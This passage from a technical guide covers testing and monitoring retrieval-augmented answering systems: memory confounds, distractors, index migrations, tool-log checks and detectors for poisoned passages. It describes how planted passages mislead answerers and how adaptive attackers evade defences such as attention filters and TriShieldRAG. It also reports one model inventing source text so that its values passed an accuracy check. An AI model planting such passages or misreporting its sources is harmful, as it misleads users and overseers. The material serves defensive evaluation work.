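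The result also depends on the answerer. With GPT-4.1 mini instead of GPT-4o mini, the gold evidence brought accuracy on the hard questions to only 70–75%.

Gold evidence does not always give the best score. On the LOONG comparisons, Chen and colleagues' answerer got 47% right with the complete gold filings and 63% with retrieved chunks. The complete filings came to about 87,000 tokens for a typical question, and this length seems to have made the answerer less accurate. A tester should therefore supply the relevant passages at about the length the answerer normally receives.

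### True but irrelevant passages

Filling the context with true passages on other subjects removes the evidence without changing the instruction or the amount of text, which avoids the main weakness of the closed-book test. But the score may measure only how well the answerer follows its instruction, as with the small Llama model in *In RAG We Trust?*, which abstained every time.

Adding irrelevant passages to the gold evidence tests how easily they distract the answerer. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used three grades of distractor in *PRGB Benchmark*. Weak distractors concern unrelated subjects, moderate ones concern closely related subjects, and hard ones give general information that may conflict with the specific answer. In one example, GPT-4o was asked when Mozart performed the Turkish March and gave the date of Bobby McFerrin's performance.

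Qwen2.5 7B scored 95.3% on the Chinese questions with five weak distractors, and 80.8% when Tan and colleagues replaced four of them with moderate and hard ones. The same change lowered the largest Qwen2.5 model's score only from 95.9% to 93.1%. The number of distractors stayed the same, so the 7B model's loss came from their content. The drops were smaller in English. For the library, a passage about another Danish architect's birthplace would be a better test than one about furniture.

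### Removing passages

A tester can check whether a reply depends on a passage by removing the passage and asking again. Guo's defence against citation laundering does this with each source, but other copies of a fact can hide the effect of removing one source.

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that testers often confuse. Removing one passage shows whether that passage was necessary, and removing every copy of a fact shows whether the reply depended on the fact being in the context, but neither test shows which copy the model used.

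Even when a test removes many random combinations of passages, a copy can hide much of a passage's influence. Yuan and colleagues tested this with ContextCite, which uses such removals to estimate each text block's influence. When the context contained a copy, the gold block received about a third of its usual credit, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together received about as much credit as a gold block normally gets alone.

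Yuan and colleagues also had a model find and verify copies before removing them. Removing those copies achieved 78% of the extra effect of removing all the copies they had annotated. Removing every block that contained the key words or numbers affected three times as much text, because a figure such as "41%" can appear with unrelated meanings. The verified method still misses copies, and its search of whole documents found only about 55% of the pages that contained them.

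Some changes in the answers are noise. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice, its answer switched between right and wrong on 3% of the control questions. A tester should therefore repeat the unchanged run before attributing a small effect to a missing passage.

### Restricting the answerer to the context

Instructing a model to answer only from the passages should prevent correct answers from memory from masking a failed search, but the instruction works less reliably when the context contains part of the evidence. In Chen and colleagues' test, the model given this instruction produced no correct answers when the context was empty. When it had retrieved passages, it answered eight Wikipedia questions correctly even though none of the passages contained the answer. It seems to have filled the gaps in the partial evidence from memory.

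*Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* found the same problem on a larger scale by reporting accuracy separately for questions with complete and incomplete gold evidence. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, were instructed to answer only from the evidence or abstain. The table gives their pooled accuracy (%) with ordinary text retrieval.

| Questions | Complete evidence | Incomplete evidence |
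|---|---|---|
| Pages of scientific articles (PubLayNet) | 56.5 | 0 |
| Links between computer-science papers (SPIQA) | 84.7 | 58.4 |
| HotpotQA, bridge questions | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| HotpotQA, comparison questions | 95.3 | 71.4 |

A *bridge question* requires finding one fact in order to find the next, such as the architect of the opera house and then his birthplace. A comparison question names both things it compares, so a guess is right about half the time. Much of the 71.4% could therefore come from guessing rather than memory. The zero for PubLayNet is also weak evidence, because retrieval missed the evidence for only three of the 30 questions.

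The study then added up to two passages that mentioned names from the question. On bridge questions, the share with complete evidence rose from 22% to 46%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 65.5%. On comparison questions, most of which already had complete evidence, accuracy rose by only one point. This control suggests the gain on bridge questions came from the recovered evidence rather than the extra text.

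Accuracy on bridge questions with complete evidence nevertheless fell from 97.7% to 91.3%, because the better search found the evidence for some harder questions and so moved them into that group. On comparison questions with incomplete evidence, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 50%, but only one question was left in that group.

The wording and layout of the prompt can also change the results. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, reran a word-matching RAG system with the same retrieved content but a baseline system's prompt style. The RAG system's ability to abstain appropriately recovered to the baseline's level with every answerer. Tan and colleagues add that telling models to refuse when evidence is insufficient favours those that follow instructions well, which is a different skill from reading documents.

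A stricter prompt may also suppress useful answers. When Long and colleagues gave HippoRAG-v2 a more cautious prompt, it declined to answer 96.5% of questions about facts the user had never mentioned, up from 57.5%. But its accuracy on questions with a false premise fell from 80.2% to 33.8%, because it mostly abstained instead of correcting the premise.

Telling an agent to use only its search results may change where its answers come from but barely change the final score. Chen and colleagues let a web-search agent decide whether to search, and 32% of its answers to the Wikipedia questions came from memory without citation. When they forced it to search and told it to use only the results, accuracy went from 83.0% to 85.7%.

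### Questions that memory cannot answer

A tester can also choose facts that the model can't have learned. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, built two collections of over 6,000 documents with the same structure. One uses real names, and the other uses invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Each of 1,200 questions has a version for both collections, so the difference

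$$\text{knowledge advantage} = \text{score with real names} - \text{score with invented names}$$

estimates how much the model's knowledge of real people and places helps.

Without documents, the models had an average F1 of about 20 out of 100 on the real names and nearly zero on the invented ones. A single search widened this gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5 mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively.

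The search also worked less well on invented names, so memory doesn't fully explain the lower score. The search used a language model to build its index, and Gu and colleagues suggest that such retrievers may work less well on unfamiliar material. When they supplied all the gold documents along with some distractors, the answerers did as well or better with invented names, possibly because no memories interfered. Invented names can therefore make the search look worse and the answerer look better than they would be on real documents. A tester should measure retrieval success on both versions before attributing the lower score to a lack of memory.

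Tan and colleagues keep the real names and change the facts. They write documents with a placeholder for a key value, such as a date, then fill it with several plausible values in turn. In the library, the biography might give Utzon's birthplace as Odense, then Esbjerg, then Aarhus. An answerer that reads the biography should change its reply each time, while one that relies on memory will keep replying "Copenhagen".

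The benchmark has 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese questions, and the main tests used three values for each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 84.9% in English, while GPT-4o scored 70.9%. In a comparison of Qwen2.5 models, around 30% of the questions got a correct answer with some values and a wrong one with others, so a test with only one value would have marked them right or wrong partly by luck.

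The placeholder test resembles poisoning because it also gives the answerer false documents. An answerer that rejects the false biography giving Odense may be doing what would score well on a poisoning test. Training a model to trust its own knowledge over false passages, as Knowledgeable-R1 does, could therefore lower its score on the placeholder test. The placeholder test measures whether the answerer follows its documents, which is desirable only if the documents are trustworthy.

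Questions about recent events avoid both strange names and altered facts, but later models may learn those events in training. Gu and colleagues point to MuSiQue, a 2021 benchmark whose questions were meant to be unanswerable without the supplied text. Llama 3.3 70B gets an F1 above 26% on them without any documents.

In tests on the live web, a search may also find the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes results that reveal only the benchmark's name or question identifiers, pages that contain the question, and pages that also give its answer. In the last case, the system can copy the answer, even to a question about yesterday's news. Testers can avoid this by using a fixed collection that they have checked for such pages.

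### Combining the results

Together, the tests narrow down the fault, but none identifies it alone. In this table, "evidence found" means all the gold evidence was in the context during the ordinary run. In the closed-book run, the model is told to use its memory.

| Ordinary score | Evidence found | Closed-book score | Score with gold evidence | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
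| High | Rarely | High | High | Search misses evidence, and memory makes up for it | Use recent or invented facts |
| High | Rarely | Low | High | Gold labels miss copies of the evidence | Remove every copy |
| High on questions that name candidates | Rarely | Low | High | Search misses evidence, and guesses make up for part of it | Compare with the chance rate |
| Low, many abstentions | Rarely | High | High | Search misses evidence, and the instruction blocks recall | Allow answers from memory |
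| Low | Rarely | Low | High | Search misses evidence, and nothing makes up for it | Look for the evidence in the index |
| Low | Usually | Any | High | Other passages distract or mislead the answerer | Remove them one at a time |
| Low | Usually | Any | Low | The answerer can't use the evidence, or the reference answers are wrong | Read the errors |

BrowseComp+ fits the second row. Chen and colleagues' system found all the labeled evidence for only 44% of the questions, yet it answered 79% correctly. Memory couldn't explain the difference, because the closed-book score was zero. The collection repeats each answer in several documents, and the original labels required the system to find every copy. When Chen and colleagues accepted any one copy, the 44% rose to 80%.

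For a worked case, suppose the library rebuilds its index and reruns 200 test questions. Correct replies fall from 163 to 158, which could be chance. But the number of questions with all the gold evidence in the context falls from 170 to 90. A librarian reads the passages for the 80 affected questions and finds the same facts in unlabelled passages for 20 of them. That leaves 60 questions that really lost their evidence, and all the lost marks are among them:

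| Run on the 60 questions | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| Before the rebuild | 55 |
| After the rebuild | 50 |
| No passages, told to use memory | 44 |
| Gold evidence only | 56 |

The gold-evidence run shows that the answerer can still answer correctly when given the right evidence. After the rebuild, the model answered 50 questions correctly, 43 of which it also answered correctly closed-book. The other seven each name two candidates. Of the questions it could not answer closed-book, 14 name two candidates, so random guessing would get seven right on average.

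The fault is therefore probably in the new index, and the model's memory and some lucky guesses make up for most of it. Supplying the missing evidence would gain the library only about six correct replies on this test. If visitors instead asked about 60 architects the model had never learned about, without naming any candidates, the library could lose nearly all 55 of the correct replies to the same fault.

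## Detecting damage in live traffic

The library could trace the fault in its rebuilt index because it had 200 questions with labelled evidence. Visitors' questions have no labelled evidence or reference answers, and a visitor who gets a fluent reply has little reason to complain. The staff can still ask the system their own questions every day, record what each search returned and count how often the assistant declines to answer.

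### Fixed probe questions

A *probe* is a question whose gold documents the staff already know. Every night, they run the same probes and check whether search still returns those documents. Because they check the search results rather than the final answer, they can detect a missing document even when the model answers correctly from its parametric knowledge.

Suppose a fault removes the evidence for a share $f$ of visitors' questions, and the staff have drawn $n$ probes at random from such questions. If search passed every probe before the fault, the chance that at least one now fails is

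$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

Twenty probes have a 99% chance of catching a fault that affects 20% of questions, but only an 18% chance of catching one that affects 1%. Raising that 18% to 95% takes about 300 probes.

Grading only the replies to the probes works much less well. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested whether accuracy on 20 fixed questions could predict accuracy on 140 others. The predictions were off by about 10 percentage points on average, so Goyal and Ray recommend using such a check to stop an obviously bad change, but not to approve a good one.

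Probes catch broken indexes, deleted documents and failed updates. They miss an article planted for a question the probes don't cover. A probe can also fail for a harmless reason, for example when a new edition replaces the expected document.

### A half-migrated index

A team can easily damage an index without noticing when it upgrades the embedding model. Two embedding models represent the same text by different vectors, so the team has to recompute every stored vector. If that job stops halfway, the software compares each new query vector with a mixture of old and new chunk vectors. Goyal and Ray tested two versions of one embedding model whose vectors have the same number of dimensions, so the software raised no error.

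The experiments used 48 invented histories with 160 questions each, and two small open models answered the questions from eight retrieved chunks. The correct answers were random codes, so the models could not have learned them in training.

| Index | Accuracy | Gain over old index | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old vectors | 42.6% | – | 48.5% |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% | 4.96 points | 52.1% |
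| All new vectors | 54.5% | 11.90 points | 60.0% |

A team that compared accuracy before and after the half-finished job would see a five-point rise and might well call the upgrade a success. The team would have to compare the result with the complete index to see the missing seven points.

Accuracy tracked retrieval closely here because the models could not answer from memory. Retrieval recall differed by 7.9 points between the half-migrated and complete indexes, and accuracy differed by 6.9.

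Goyal and Ray also measured where ordinary errors came from. Their retrieval system fell 45 points short of perfect accuracy, and supplying the correct chunks recovered 36.4 points, or 81% of the shortfall. The 81% applies to a simple search with no reranker, and it does not measure how much of the migration loss came from retrieval.

Staff can test for a half-finished migration without asking the system any questions. They embed a few stored chunks again with the current model and compare the results with the stored vectors. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, while Goyal and Ray measured 0.904 between vectors from the two versions. If half of the stored vectors are old, a random sample of ten chunks will include at least one of them 99.9% of the time.

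In *TriShieldRAG*, a study of a three-layer defence against poisoning, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) used the same check at seven positions in each index. They wanted to rule out a one-row shift, which would attach each vector to a neighbouring document's text and make search return the wrong passages without an error message. The check only tests whether the text and vectors match, so it would not detect a false article or a biography missing from the index.

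### Records of what search returned

For ordinary traffic, the staff can record which passages the system retrieves for each question, with their scores and sources. They can later rerun a sample of the questions and count how many of the same passages come back. If the collection hasn't changed, a sudden drop in overlap suggests a change in the index or the search software. The drop doesn't show whether the change was harmful, since a successful upgrade also changes the results. This comparison also can't detect evidence that was already missing when the records began.

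A similar comparison measures what a fast index misses. Mohanty and colleagues compared approximate search with an exhaustive search of 2.7 million passages. At its fastest setting, approximate search found 72% of the exhaustive search's top five passages. At a slower setting, which still examined only 0.24% of the index's cells, it found 98%. The comparison needs no gold labels, but it assumes the exhaustive results are correct, so it can't detect a poor embedding model or a false document.

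Changes in similarity scores are harder to interpret. If Utzon's biography disappears, the next-best chunk probably matches the question less well, so the top score falls. A planted article usually matches well and raises it. The two faults could cancel out in a daily average, and a new embedding model may change the whole scale. Checking the pattern of scores within each question avoids the averaging problem, but Dahal and Xiong's detectors of this kind failed when all five top passages were planted.

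The staff can also count how often each source, and each recently added document, appears in the retrieved context. This would expose a new website that suddenly supplies passages for hundreds of questions, but not one planted article about one architect or a false edit to a source that search already returns every day. The counts also change for harmless reasons, such as an exhibition that makes visitors ask about the same building.

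### Whether the required lookups happened

A search agent can also fail by not searching. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes this in a service that extracts values from electronics datasheets. A setting that forced replies into a fixed format had disabled one model's tools, so the model never opened the datasheets. It invented source text to go with its values and still passed the accuracy check. A person found the fault by reading the log of tool calls.

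Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that check this log automatically when the extracted value is correct. One flags a run if the agent never opened any part of the datasheet. The other flags a run if the agent opened it but never used text search or table extraction, the tools it would need for a second look.

The rules caught all 50 faults in a test, but Ye and Lin planted those faults by withholding exactly the tools the rules check for, which they acknowledge guaranteed perfect recall. The rules also raised no flags on 207 clean runs. Those runs covered only 25 different claims, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11% per claim. In live use, only 14 of the service's 126 jobs could have raised a flag, and none did.

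The log records that a lookup happened but not whether it found the right document. Ye and Lin tested this by serving the agent pages from a different component's datasheet. In six runs the agent answered from the wrong pages, but the rules did not flag them because it had used its tools normally. A simple extra check searched the intended datasheet for the text the agent had quoted, and it flagged all 11 runs on the wrong datasheet that included a quotation. The check would also flag a run that paraphrased the right datasheet, so a person still has to review the flagged runs.

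### Details missing from the tool output

Logs can also be misleading if they contain only the text that a tool printed. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 documents. One of its search tools returned at most 20 results, so for 1920 it reported "Found 20 document(s)" although 4,772 matched. An agent can honestly report from this output that the archive has 20 documents from 1920, and a verifier that compares the reply with the output will find that they agree.

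Jeffries wrote a second version of each output that included the missing details and gave both versions to the same models. The table shows how often agents made unsupported claims and how often verifiers accepted a false answer that Jeffries had written in advance.

| Missing detail | Unsupported claims, original → corrected | False answers accepted, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool searched | 100% → 8% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
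| How many documents matched | 62% → 0% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% → 20% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an identifier used | 100% → 94% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |

Across the first three rows, three verifiers each judged 30 wrong answers. They went from accepting the answers in all 90 verdicts to rejecting them in all 90. The corrected outputs also told the models how to handle the new details, so the details alone may not explain all of the agents' improvement.

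A separate test collected two verdicts on each of 46 false answers that agents had given. Verifiers given only the original output accepted the answers in 88 of 92 verdicts when asked whether the output supported them. Asking whether the answers were correct made no real difference (90 of 92). With the missing facts added, verifiers accepted the answers in 56 verdicts when asked about support and in none when asked about correctness.

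A monitor that scores faithfulness to context can miss the same damage, because it compares the reply with text that may already be incomplete. The search software should therefore record the limits of each search, such as the total number of matches and the amount of text searched. More explicit labels barely helped with the identifiers, and Jeffries concludes that software has to validate the identifiers. All the cases came from known defects in one system, so the rates don't show how common such defects are elsewhere.

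### Abstention rates

An assistant that declines more often than usual may be losing its evidence. With the symbols used earlier for retrieval success and abstention,

$$\text{abstention rate} = s\,d_1 + (1-s)\,d_0,$$

so if retrieval success falls by $\Delta$ and the other two rates stay the same, abstentions rise by $\Delta(d_0-d_1)$. In von Däniken and colleagues' fact-checking results, a 20-point loss of retrieval would raise abstentions by 8.7 points for Qwen3.5 and 3.6 points for Apertus. On Natural Questions, where Apertus declined only 4% of the time after a failed search, the rise could not exceed 0.8 points. Abstention is a useful alarm only for an answerer that actually abstains, and the staff need to measure that before relying on it.

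With stronger models, missing answers can be a much clearer sign of retrieval damage. When Ye and Lin made every lookup return either nothing or the wrong datasheet, Claude and GPT-5.1 answered in only 8 of 100 runs, and none of the answers was right. But damage is easier to detect when the questions ask for exact values from technical documents. If asked where a famous architect was born, the same models might well answer from what they learned in training.

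Abstention rates are mostly a poor way to detect poisoning, because a planted article gives the assistant something to answer with. The rate can even improve, since it falls when the assistant answers "Malmö" instead of refusing. It also depends on what visitors ask, so a school project on obscure architects could raise it without any fault in the system. If the rate rises but the nightly probes still pass, a change in visitors' questions is the more likely explanation.

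### Signals that point to planted passages

Poisoning detectors look for traces that planted text leaves in the retrieved passages or the reply. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) uses *attention*, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each word of its input. For each passage, its filter adds up the attention that the passage's most-attended words receive as the model writes the reply, then removes passages whose totals are unusually high compared with the others. If the assistant writes "Malmö", an unusually large share of the attention should go to the words in the planted article that state or imply it.

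Using attention adds almost no computation, because the model calculates it anyway. If the answering model is closed, an open model can supply the attention instead. The filter raised accuracy by up to about 20% over earlier defences, but it assumes that most of the retrieved passages are genuine and that at least two of them support the right answer. If only one biography gives Utzon's birthplace, that biography could look like the anomaly. Choudhary and colleagues also built attacks that hide the attention signal. These attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time, though *Through the Stealth Lens* reports that they require a lot of computation.

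Another signal is the effect of leaving a passage out, which Guo's defence against citation laundering also measures. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, score passage $i$ by

$$A_i = (1-s_i) + \lambda\max(0,\Delta H_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the replies with and without the passage, and $\Delta H_i$ is the fall in the model's uncertainty when the passage is gone. The constant $\lambda$, set to 0.5, controls how much the second term counts. The system drops the passage with the highest score and answers again. Two planted articles that agree would hide each other's influence, as copies of a true fact do. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and have not yet measured it.

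Both signals depend on the planted passage influencing the reply. When the assistant reads the false article and still answers "Copenhagen", they have little to detect. Leaving passages out might even flag the biography, since removing it could change the reply most.

Other detectors examine the passages themselves, so they can work even when the reply is right. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two. One of them, RAGMask, hides a few words of a document at a time and remeasures the document's similarity to the question. If hiding certain words makes the similarity drop sharply, RAGMask discards those words and ranks the document again. A document that ranked high because of a few inserted words then falls down the list.

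RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the vectors of different combinations. It then runs a search for each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often. Five fragments taken three at a time give ten combinations. If two fragments are poisoned, nine of the ten combinations contain at least one, but only three contain both. Averaging helps if a single poisoned fragment is too weak to get the document retrieved.

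RAGPart and RAGMask both made search return poisoned documents less often across four retrievers. RAGPart did slightly better at this, while RAGMask kept more of the genuine results. RAGMask needs many extra runs of the embedding model, for example 1,000 per question with 20 candidate documents of 500 tokens each and 10 tokens hidden at a time. RAGPart does most of its computation in advance but multiplies the number of searches.

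Neither can catch a passage that is simply on topic and false. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. The whole sentence is relevant to a question about France's capital, so no particular word makes it suspiciously similar to the question.

Planted passages often resemble each other because they all argue for the same false answer. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten passages instead of five, groups similar ones and removes the most suspicious group of three or more. On average, this removed 87–100% of the planted passages and 0–10% of the genuine ones, depending on the attack and the question set. One or two planted passages cannot form such a group on their own.

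True passages can resemble each other too. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection, the filter removed 35.6% of the genuine passages, and accuracy was 72% instead of 90%. In one poisoned case, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. The filter removed five false passages and all four true ones, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The model still gave the right county, so the case counted as a success in the end-to-end score.

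### When the attacker adapts

The table compares three of the defences. The tests used different questions, models and definitions of success, so the rows don't rank them.

| Defence | Attack success, without → with | Genuine evidence lost | Cost per question | After the attacker adapted, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 10.1% → 0% | Recall@5 fell from 0.318 to 0.274 in the worst case | 6 model calls instead of 1 | Not tested |
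| GuardRAG | 77% → 6% | 11.4% of passages with no attack | 7.7 seconds, no extra model calls | 77% → 23% |
| TriShieldRAG | 79% → 1% | A genuine passage on 11 of 100 questions with no attack | Up to 6 model calls instead of 1 | 56% → 62% |

TriShieldRAG screens documents as they enter the collection, ranks retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, and has three models from different companies vote on the answer. The entry filter accounted for almost all of the fall in the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. Once the attacker adapted, that filter blocked none of 500 planted documents, and the full defence did slightly worse than no defence. On HotpotQA, where the defence had also worked well at first, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with it and 86% without it.

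The later layers failed because they used the same poisoned context. The ranking favoured passages that agreed with each other, as the planted ones did. When the models disagreed, the system discarded the passage it rated least trustworthy, which was often the genuine one. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that layers which judge the retrieved passages as a group don't provide independent protection.

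Agreement between the three models is also an unreliable way to detect planted passages. It averaged 0.94 with no planted passages and 0.84 when three or four of the five were planted, so disagreement gives some warning when only some of the passages are planted. With all five planted, agreement rose to 0.96 while the attack succeeded on 99% of questions.

### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if poisoning is rare. Suppose 0.1% of visitors' questions retrieve a planted passage, and a detector catches 95% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 questions:

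| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage retrieved | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No planted passage | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of questions with a planted passage, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}.$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. A test on 207 clean runs is too small to establish a rate that low, even if it produces no false alarms.

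GuardRAG's filter falls far short of this standard. Its grouping step removed an average of 0.8 passages per clean question. Each removal takes out three to ten passages, so the filter must have acted on 8% to 27% of clean questions. At 0.1% prevalence, even with perfect detection and the 8% figure, only about one alarm in 80 would be real. That may be acceptable for an automatic filter, since accuracy on the clean questions stayed at 90%, but it would overwhelm a librarian who had to investigate each alarm.

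A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Running such a detector, with the same error rates, on the 1,094 flagged questions would leave about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones. If both detectors rely on the same feature, they will tend to flag the same harmless passages, and the share of real alarms may barely rise above 9%. They may also miss the same attacks, as TriShieldRAG's later layers did.

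Grouping alarms by document instead of by question should also reduce the work. The 95 real alarms may all come from a few planted articles, while the 999 false ones are probably spread over many harmless passages. A librarian could start with the articles that cause the most alarms. This won't help find an article planted for a single, rarely asked question.
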